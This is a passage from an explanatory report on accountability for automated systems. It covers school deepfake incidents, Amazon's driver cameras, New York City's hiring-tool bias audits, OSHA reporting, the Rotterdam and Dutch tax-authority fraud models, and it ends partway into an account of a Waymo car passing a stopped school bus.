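The table paraphrases the questions, except for the quotation. The 18% figure includes images of celebrities and fictional characters. Of the teens who had created such content or knew someone who had, 63% said it depicted themselves or people they knew, or about 11% of everyone surveyed.

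EdCal's *Survey deepfake images more common than educators think* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology attributed the gap between pupils and teachers in the first survey to many incidents never coming to the attention of adults in authority. In the later survey, however, the figure for teachers (21%, from a newsletter by the Center) is higher than the figure for pupils (12%). Every teacher in a school may learn of an incident through a staff meeting, while many pupils never hear of it. Both questions count people who know of at least one incident, so even in a school where every teacher knows of one, teachers could be unaware of most incidents.

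Only 13% of the teens in the Common Sense survey said they would be comfortable talking to a teacher or school counsellor about disturbing AI-generated content, compared with 42% for parents and 48% for close friends. Suppose that 6% of the pupils in a school of 1,000 are victims and that 13% of those victims tell staff. Staff would hear from about eight of the 60 victims. They could learn of more cases, because friends and parents also report incidents, as the girls at Sixth Ward did for one another.

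Some estimates are much higher. In a George Mason University survey of 557 people aged 13 to 18, described in Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*, more than a third said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without their consent. This is hard to reconcile with Thorn's results, because if a third of teens were victims, far more than 10% would probably know one, unless most victims told nobody.

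Evidence that disappears, like the Snapchat messages at Sixth Ward, also seems to be common. Among teens who had shared AI-generated sexual content or knew someone who had, 55% named disappearing posts as a way of sharing it, more than named either private group chats or direct messages.

### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Publishing a deepfake of a minor to humiliate or harass them is punishable by up to three years in prison.

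Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that mainly host users' content to run a removal process. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and helps the platform find it. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that don't comply.

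This process could help a girl whose picture is on a public page, but it would have done little at Sixth Ward, even if it had been in force. The girls had not seen the images, so they could not easily have identified them for Snapchat, and the fight happened about seven hours after their first report.

The Act does not require a school that learns of an image to investigate, report it to the police, preserve evidence or help the family ask for its removal. Title IX, which forbids sex discrimination in schools that receive federal money, requires more. Under the rules in force in August 2025, once any school employee had been told about sexual harassment, the school had to offer the pupil support, such as a change of schedule. But to win damages, a pupil generally has to show that the school was deliberately indifferent. The district has a reasonable defence because it began interviewing pupils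 the same morning, although the decision about the bus weakens it.

A Pennsylvania case may clarify what else schools owe their pupils. *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* (Varona, 2026) reports that more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school and several unnamed AI companies in June 2026 over hundreds of images of at least 59 girls. *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (WHP 580, 2026) identifies the school as Lancaster Country Day School and reports that the families accuse it of allowing further harm by failing to tell the police. The school argues that it met its legal duties and has asked the court to dismiss the case. Even if the families win, a duty to call the police would not have changed much at Sixth Ward, where a deputy knew about the complaint on the first morning and the boy still rode the same bus.

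## Employers' cameras and New York City's hiring-tool audits

At Sixth Ward Middle School, pupils held the evidence and staff could not see it. In many workplaces the company holds the video, so a worker who wants to dispute a mistake has to rely on the company to check it. Amazon's delivery vans are a well-documented example, and the cameras that film the drivers also help to set their pay.

### Cameras that score drivers

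In 2021 Amazon began fitting delivery vans with Driveri, a camera system made by Netradyne. One lens faces the road, one faces the driver and two face the sides, according to HotHardware's *Why Are Amazon's AI Camera Overlords Punishing Good Delivery Drivers?* *Eyes on Drivers* explains that the system combines video with motion sensors to look for 16 unsafe behaviours, including texting, speeding and driving without a seatbelt. When it detects one, it warns the driver and automatically uploads a clip. Amazon said that more than half of its US delivery fleet had the cameras, according to a report by the technology news site Motherboard, copied in the AI Incident Database.

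The drivers work for smaller companies that deliver for Amazon. Carscoops reports that both Amazon and the delivery company can view the clips. The clips affect a weekly safety score, which determines bonuses, prizes and extra pay.

Drivers in five states told Motherboard that the cameras penalised them unfairly, and Fortune (2023) later reported similar complaints from another driver. The complaints are of different kinds, and watching the clip would not resolve all of them:

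| Complaint | Example | Would the clip help the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread an action | It treated scratching as dangerous | Yes, if a person watches it |
| The software blamed the wrong driver | Another car cut into the van's lane | Yes, if the clip shows the road and starts early enough |
| The rule is too strict | It flagged a sip of coffee, which is legal | No, because the clip confirms what the driver did |

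Jamie Gomez, a former driver in Sugar Land, Texas, said his camera logged events that never happened, which lowered his score. He had won prizes before the cameras arrived. Video from the van could settle his claim more easily than body-camera footage could explain the gun alert at Kenwood, because the van's camera films the same scene that the software judges. But Amazon and his former employer control the clips, and neither is a public body subject to public records requests.

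Amazon says drivers can appeal and that its staff review appeals by hand. The owner of a delivery company in Washington state told Motherboard that this did not work. According to DesignTAXI, he said hundreds of appeals were waiting, too many for staff to review before the weekly score came out. An appeal that succeeds after the score comes out helps the driver only if Amazon also corrects the score and pays the missing bonus.

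The backlog depends on how many reviewers Amazon is willing to pay. If a delivery company has 300 appeals waiting and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, clearing them would take 15 hours. Doing this for a hundred such companies in a week would take nearly 40 full-time reviewers, which a company of Amazon's size can afford.

The owner also suspected that Amazon was using the cameras to avoid paying delivery companies and their drivers more than the minimum, because the number of bonuses had fallen since the cameras arrived. Bonuses would also fall if the cameras were catching bad driving that previously went unnoticed. Amazon says the cameras have reduced accidents and distracted driving. That could be true even if the software often makes mistakes, since a driver who expects a warning may put the phone away. Amazon could help settle the dispute by publishing how many events the software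 flagged, how many drivers appealed and how many appeals succeeded.

Amazon expanded its driver-monitoring cameras to the UK despite the complaints. OECD's *Amazon's AI Driver Monitoring System Causes Worker Harm and Privacy Concerns* (2022), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, says errors in the American system had already wrongly cost drivers bonuses. The entry makes the harm easier to find but gives drivers no way to recover the money.

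Amazon rewards truck companies differently. Its freight service, Relay, has an optional scheme that pays companies with dashboard cameras an extra two to five cents for each collision-free mile, according to Amazon. A company with 100,000 such miles would earn an extra $2,000 to $5,000. A collision is much easier to verify than a glance at the radio, because it usually leaves damage and often involves another driver who can describe it.

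### Who decides which hiring tools the law covers

New York City has tried to make employers publish evidence about another kind of workplace software, the tools they use to hire and promote people. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires audits of some of these tools, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

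The law applies to software that uses techniques such as machine learning or statistical modelling to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

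Suppose two employers buy the same CV-screening program. One interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and the other gives the program's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight. Only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs one, and an applicant has no formal way to challenge that decision.

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the law does not let applicants sue.

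These duties fall on the employer, not the vendor. *Null Compliance* points out that employers usually lease such tools, and that neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the tools' training data and internal workings. An auditor may therefore be able to report how many people a tool rejected but not find out why.

### What a bias audit measures

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, it is

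impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, which means the tool selects women 60% as often as men.

US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of discrimination worth investigating. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.60, keep using the tool and still comply with the city's law. But the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue under federal law, which gives the employer a good reason not to publish it.

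Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can hide the effect of a stricter cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews a third as often as men.

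Combining results from different jobs can hide differences too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to merge data from different positions and even different employers. An invented example shows how this could mislead an applicant:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60, for women |
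| Office manager | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60, for men |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

A woman who applied for an engineering job would see a perfect ratio in the combined audit, even though the tool selected women for that job much less often than men.

Another problem is that some applicants don't state their sex or race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) examined 116 audits and found that many of the tools could violate the four-fifths rule once the missing data were taken into account. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women, and ten of 50 people who did not state their sex. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90 without the third group. If all 50 people in that group were women, the true ratio would be 55/150 ÷ 0.50, or about 0.73. That is unlikely, but an auditor without the missing data cannot rule it out.

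An audit can also leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids drawing conclusions from very few people, but *Null Compliance* found that most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups. Small groups that already face discrimination may therefore learn the least from the audits.

### Why a missing audit proves little

*Null Compliance* describes how 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits by 391 employers in autumn 2023. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two job sites. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

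The researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have used them in a way that the law does not cover. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or have put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Still others may have been unaware of the law or deliberately withheld an audit. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that publish audits, but they can't tell how many others are breaking the law by not publishing one.

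When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Without an audit, nobody outside the company can tell whether the law protected applicants there from a biased tool or denied them one that was fairer than the company's recruiters.

The high impact ratios in published audits are weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because employers with bad results have the most to lose by publishing them. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.80, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search.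 The researchers could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing the 116 audits. The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, but the law may not cover much of that software, so comparing the two figures doesn't give a rate of violations either.

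The city had no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. A rejected applicant who looked a year later might find an audit of a different version of the tool. Gerchick and colleagues made permanent copies of the audits they found, but one report disappeared before they had properly saved it. A central city archive would prevent such losses at little cost.

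### The Comptroller checks the city's work

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the work when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described an "education-first approach" and said there had not been many complaints.

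In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to Hoodline (2026), the department had received just two complaints.

The Comptroller's auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's phone line for complaints and information. DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

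Lost calls probably explain only a small part of why there were so few complaints. If both complaints had come by telephone and real callers had fared as badly as the auditors, they would represent about eight attempts in two years, in a city of more than eight million people. A more important reason is probably that applicants do not know when software has rejected them or whether the law covers it. An employer that wrongly decides the law does not apply will also not send the notice that could prompt a complaint.

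The department had reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem, while the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality and independence of the hiring-tool audits, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. The findings were not final rulings, and one company could account for several, so they do not show that 17 companies broke the law. But the gap between the two reviews suggests that the department did not check carefully. It had not used its own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about potential violations.

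A bigger weakness was that the department took all 32 companies from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits, so even a perfect review would have missed any employer that used a covered tool without publishing an audit. To look for such employers, the Comptroller's auditors examined federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, leads that the department had not routinely followed.

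The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to improve complaint handling, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. These recommendations were the most likely to identify employers that publish nothing, so the improvements it accepted would mainly help applicants who already suspected a problem.

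### A more active department in 2026

Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over the department in 2026. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) told the City Council in May that the department could now employ 561 people, its highest number ever, although only 409 posts were filled. He listed settlements and legal action involving delivery apps, restaurant franchises and a used-car dealer, but none concerning hiring software.

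By October, Levine's plans for AI stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The following month, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools and prepare for an inquiry, noting that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. A subpoena could reveal how much weight an employer gives to a tool's scores, which determines whether the law applies.

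The City Council has not closed the gap. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect city employees but does not change what private employers must publish. Council members have also proposed an AI watchdog office with a complaints portal. A portal could prevent calls from being misrouted, but applicants would still need a reason to use it. The city could instead require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and, if so, why it thinks the law does not apply. An employer that did not respond would then be breaking a rule that the city could easily check.

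Other states are trying different rules. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend to discriminate. Illinois also requires notice, but in June it postponed work on the detailed rules. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to name the tool and describe the data it uses, but it won't require an audit. Unlike New York City's law, the Illinois law targets the harm itself. A worker would still need evidence of the discriminatory effect, which an audit covering the worker's own job could provide.

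### What OSHA learns after an injury

A lost bonus or a rejected application does not count as a workplace injury. When an employee is physically hurt, US employers have duties to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency:

| What happened | What the employer must do | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|
| A death within 30 days of a work-related incident | Report it to OSHA | 8 hours |
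| A hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours of an incident | Report it to OSHA | 24 hours |
| A work-related injury that requires time off, restricted duties or treatment beyond first aid | Record it in the employer's injury log and fill in an incident form | 7 days |

Businesses with ten or fewer employees are generally exempt from keeping the injury log but still have to report the most serious cases.

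A report to OSHA includes the time and place, the people hurt and a short description of the incident. On the incident form, the employer also records what the employee was doing, what tools or equipment they were using, what happened, and what object or substance directly harmed them. The form has no question about whether software directed, timed or monitored the work.

If a robot crushed a worker's hand, the injury form would probably mention the robot. But suppose software raises a warehouse worker's target from 80 boxes an hour to 100, and she strains her back trying to keep up. Her employer could truthfully write that she felt a sharp pain and strained her back while lifting boxes, and that the object involved was a box. An OSHA inspector could later ask for records of the target, but would first need a reason to suspect that it mattered.

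OSHA's reporting rules also leave a gap for delivery drivers. Employers do not have to notify OSHA of a death or hospital admission caused by a crash on a public road, unless the crash happens in a construction zone. If a driver swerved after a camera's sudden warning, crashed and was admitted to hospital, the delivery company would normally have to record the injury but not report it to OSHA straight away. Federal crash-reporting rules for automated vehicles would not apply either, because a person was driving the van.

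The injury records are still easier to obtain than the van clips. If an injured employee asks for their own incident form, the employer must provide a copy by the end of the next business day. Since 2024, workplaces with at least 100 employees in certain hazardous industries have also had to send OSHA details from their forms every year, and OSHA publishes much of this information. A researcher could search the descriptions for words such as "robot" or "algorithm", but would miss cases where the form doesn't mention the technology involved, such as a warehouse worker's form that mentions only a box.

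## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam and in the Dutch tax authority

Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists obtained the model. In the same years, the national tax authority used a similar model on claims for childcare benefit. The authority's treatment of parents led the Dutch cabinet to resign in January 2021.

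### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

Rotterdam developed its model with the consultancy Accenture and a local university. The model was trained on past investigations, comparing what the city knew about people beforehand with what investigators then found. According to the city's own report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), a case counted as unlawful if the city reclaimed money, or ended or adjusted the benefit. The team did not try to predict deliberate fraud because the data could not always show intent. The model therefore did not distinguish someone who forgot to report a new flatmate from someone who hid one.

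An early version rated people whose recorded address was in Suriname or Breda as unusually likely to be receiving welfare unlawfully. Investigators had probably discovered where these people really lived and then corrected the address, so the data already reflected the result of the investigation. The team fixed this by reconstructing each record as it stood before the investigation.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes the version of the scoring model that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021. It had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions and was built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare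 recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked in an average year.

Some of these people only had to send documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly searched their laundry and counted their toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a lower benefit, a large repayment demand or no benefit at all.

In a 2017 pilot, investigators ended a benefit or reclaimed money in about 40% of high-scoring cases and 30% of cases in a control group. The project team estimated that 3,000 investigations a year would save about €2 million, or roughly €670 each. Later internal documents described the model as 50% better than random selection. Investigators found violations in about 21% of randomly selected cases, so with a model 50% better they would find violations in about 32% of cases and nothing in about two-thirds.

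Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". The pilot suggests it was somewhat better than that, but a city needs a strong reason to send investigators into people's homes when they will usually find nothing wrong.

### The city's auditors

Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised the model two years before the journalists published their test. Unlike the auditors of New York's hiring tools, the office's researchers can see any municipal document they consider necessary, according to its research manual, the *onderzoekshandboek*.

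Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a summary of the 2021 audit, reports that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and nobody with final responsibility for them. The auditors could not trace how officials had made ethical choices about the welfare model. A recipient invited to an investigation had no good way to learn what part the model had played. The auditors also warned that some inputs, such as low literacy, could act as proxies, indirectly revealing traits like ethnicity. The city accepted all six recommendations.

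The audit quickly drew national attention. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021) records that two members of the lower house of parliament asked the government about it in April 2021.

Rotterdam stopped using the model later that year. A WIRED story, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, links the decision to the auditors' criticism. The city told Braun and colleagues that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the inputs four times. Both explanations may be true. The city also confirmed that it had never used the script in its code that checks whether certain groups are over-represented among the high scores, so it is unclear how thorough those assessments were.

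The city council asked for a second audit. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* reports that its criticism was considerably milder.

### Journalists test the model

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, wanted to test a government model. It sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities its journalists contacted, only Rotterdam gave them its trained model. They published the results with WIRED in March 2023.

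Rotterdam first released the model's source code, list of inputs and evaluations, then the model itself after months of negotiation. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead. The web file behind those charts contained the training data, without names or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the data. They kept it for their analysis and decided to delete it after publication. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities disclose less.

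The journalists first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. A difference between them might come from something else, such as age, so they also made two copies of the data. To test gender, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and left everything else unchanged. The model passes this test if

P(high risk | woman, *c*) = P(high risk | man, *c*)

where *c* stands for all the other characteristics. In words, two people who differ only in gender should have the same chance of a high-risk score, which the journalists defined as one in the top 10%.

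Some groups were much more likely than others to get such a score:

| Groups compared | Relative chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch, with other traits unchanged | 2.2 times |
| Women against men | 1.25 times |
| People with financial difficulties against people without | More than 2 times |
| Mothers with financial difficulties against men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
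| Migrant mothers against single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

The language result is the most troubling, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect discrimination based on origin. Rotterdam later agreed that its language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

Age affected the score more than any other factor, and young people scored higher. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023), but the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of that size would have included about 880.

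The test could not show whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because the journalists did not have the outcomes of the investigations. Suppose the model flags 20 of 100 people with poor Dutch and ten of 100 with good Dutch. If investigators find violations by eight of the 20 and four of the ten, 40% of the flags are correct in both groups. If they find violations by four of the 20 and six of the ten, 20% of the flags are correct in the first group and 60% in the second.

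About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random checks, so the exact ratios might differ among ordinary recipients. Changing one trait at a time also created some unlikely profiles, such as pensioners with toddlers. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results. They tested only one year's version, although 70% of its inputs had also been in the first version.

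Other Dutch municipalities have used weaker tools. In Nissewaard, near Rotterdam, the research organisation TNO found that a fraud algorithm gave different results for the same input, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021). The municipality stopped using it. Someone with access to the system could easily find such a fault by entering the same person twice, but they would have to think of trying it. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a crude scorecard that more than 100 municipalities used over two decades.

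### The tax authority's risk model

The tax authority's benefits office began using its own risk model in 2013. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision by the Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model as a self-learning algorithm that used dozens of indicators to score every new or changed childcare benefit claim each month. An employee then checked the 100 highest-scoring claims by hand.

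From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator in the score was whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreign nationality combined with other indicators could raise the score, which made a check more likely. The office added the indicator because of what its staff found in earlier checks. The regulator found it unlawful and discriminatory. Many foreigners living legally in the Netherlands are entitled to the benefit, so the regulator concluded that the office should have asked about the right to claim, not nationality alone. The minister accepted this and admitted that the indicator had no proper, objective justification.

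Staff also discriminated without the model. In 2014, after one suspected fraud, they looked up everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. The list included 6,074 people who had applied for childcare benefit.

The risk model probably caused only a small part of the scandal. At 100 claims a month, it would have selected 8,400 claims in seven years, and many of those checks may have harmed nobody. Most of the damage came from what the authority did after it suspected a family. It could demand a full year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some parents tens of thousands of euros in debt.

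### Years of complaints

Parents complained long before the government fell. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority for stopping the benefits of 232 families in 2014. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated the wider practice from 2018.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The authority stops the benefits of the 232 families |
| April 2017 | The privacy regulator receives a tip about the use of dual nationality |
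| August 2017 | The ombudsman criticises the authority |
| 2018–2019 | *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws publish their investigations |
| July 2020 | The regulator reports unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry finds "unprecedented injustice" |
| January 2021 | The cabinet resigns |
| December 2021 | The regulator announces a €2.75 million fine |
| April 2022 | The regulator fines the authority another €3.7 million |

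It took about three years for the ombudsman to confirm that the 232 families had a serious grievance, and more than three years longer for the cabinet to resign. According to Computable, a Dutch technology news site, the affair played an important part in the cabinet's fall. The resignation affected ministers less than it might seem, because an election was only two months away and Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to lead the next cabinet.

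Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's timeline, lists both fines against the tax authority. The regulator imposed the first more than four years after the tip. The second was for a blacklist of suspected fraud that held data on about 244,000 people. Both fines mainly moved public money from one part of the state to another, so the regulator's findings probably put more pressure on the authority than the fines did.

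### Compensation and the missing documents

Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. The government told the upper house of parliament that victims had received just over €1.7 billion in total by the end of 2025 (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The average was about €40,400 per parent, which implies roughly 42,000 recipients. About 60% received the minimum.

By then officials had assessed all 69,000-plus applications, but many parents were still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as damage to their health. In September 2026 a foundation that handles most of these claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government expects to miss its target of finishing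 by the end of 2027, and that each year of delay costs about €200 million. The budget for the whole recovery operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 in compensation each, that would be at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the ministry's reply that nobody can establish the number without reassessing every file. The government does not plan to do that or to reclaim any money. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the mistaken payments had delayed help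 for actual victims.

The evidence is incomplete too. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the cabinet said it regretted not telling parliament sooner about a "data vault" containing tens of millions of documents on the scandal. Joop's *En maar blijven liegen*, an opinion site's summary of reporting by RTL Nieuws, says that officials had known of problems with the vault since mid-2025 and deliberately kept it from the government's records inspectorate until April 2026. Two ministers had maintained that officials found the vault by chance.

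A lawyer for hundreds of parents and business owners has filed a criminal complaint accusing officials of withholding or concealing evidence, according to Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026). Prosecutors would have to show what the officials knew and intended. But the data vault already casts doubt on whether a parliamentary inquiry and years of national news coverage are enough to bring out the records.

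### Did scale make the difference?

Both systems learned from past data to select people for checks by hand, and both operated under the same national and European privacy law. What outsiders learned about them, and what happened to those responsible, differed sharply:

| | Rotterdam | Tax authority |
|---|---|---|
| First year of use | 2017 | 2013 |
| First critical finding about the model by an official body | Audit office, 2021 | Privacy regulator, 2020 |
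| Independent technical test | Journalists ran the trained model | None known |
| Fine | None known for the model | €6.45 million in total, only partly for the model |
| Political consequence | City withdrew the model | Cabinet resigned |
| Compensation | No known scheme | More than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 |

Rotterdam's model therefore received closer technical scrutiny, and sooner after the city began using it, but the tax authority faced much heavier sanctions.

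The tax authority did far more harm than Rotterdam, which probably explains most of the difference in compensation and political consequences. A demand for tens of thousands of euros can ruin a family, while many of the people Rotterdam flagged went through a stressful investigation but kept their benefits. Still, families had been in trouble for years before the government compensated them, so the greater harm did not bring a quicker response.

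The objection also makes the cabinet's resignation poor evidence about accountability for AI. Parliament was responding mainly to how officials pursued parents, and much of that would have been wrong even if they had chosen the families by hand.

It is fairer to compare only the penalties for biased selection. The tax authority was fined partly for using nationality. Rotterdam faced no known fine for using language skills, which can reveal much the same thing. The regulator does act on local matters. Holla's timeline includes a €50,000 fine from 2022 over camera cars, listed under Rotterdam and the police. The city may have avoided a fine over the model because it had withdrawn it, or because the regulator had received a tip about the tax authority and not about Rotterdam. This part of the comparison suggests that a national body is more likely to face a penalty, but two cases are too few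 to show that scale is the reason.

Both systems came under scrutiny without video evidence. Footage of a home visit in Rotterdam could show an investigator counting toothbrushes, but finding out that the model would have given the same person a lower score if they spoke better Dutch required access to the model. For the tax authority, the regulator relied on internal documents and officials' explanations.

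The national scandal has not yet led to open testing of the tax authority's tools. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had to press the tax authority for a plan to test the instruments it uses to select people for checks. The regulator's *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) shows that the plan arrived in December 2025, more than five years after the regulator reported on the childcare model.

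### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to find bias before putting a model into regular use. Its Smart Check scored new welfare applications to help decide which needed further investigation. The designers left out traits such as nationality and gender. The city gave journalists extensive access to the project, and Lighthouse Reports analysed it.

Even without those traits, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others in early tests. The team reduced the difference by giving some examples in the training data more weight. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

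Amsterdam's pilot shows that correcting a model on old cases may not make it fair on new ones, though a single pilot cannot show that every such model will be biased. The city discovered this by comparing the model's predictions with the results of investigations for each group. Rotterdam had recorded the outcomes needed for the same comparison but withheld them from the journalists on privacy grounds. It could have run the comparison itself and published only the totals.

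## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

In November 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, to keep its driverless cars off the road while school buses were running. The cars had repeatedly driven past buses that had stopped for children. Waymo refused, but twelve days later, after an email from the national road-safety regulator, it decided to recall the software.

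Rotterdam and the Dutch tax authority ran different systems and did different amounts of harm, which makes them hard to compare. In Austin, the school district and the regulator dealt with the same cars and conduct, so the case is a better guide to what a national investigation adds.

### A video from Atlanta

A school bus that is picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers generally have to stop until the bus driver retracts the sign, although state laws differ for wide or divided roads.

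On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached a stopped bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the opening record of a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation, the car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed near children getting off, then passed the extended stop arm.

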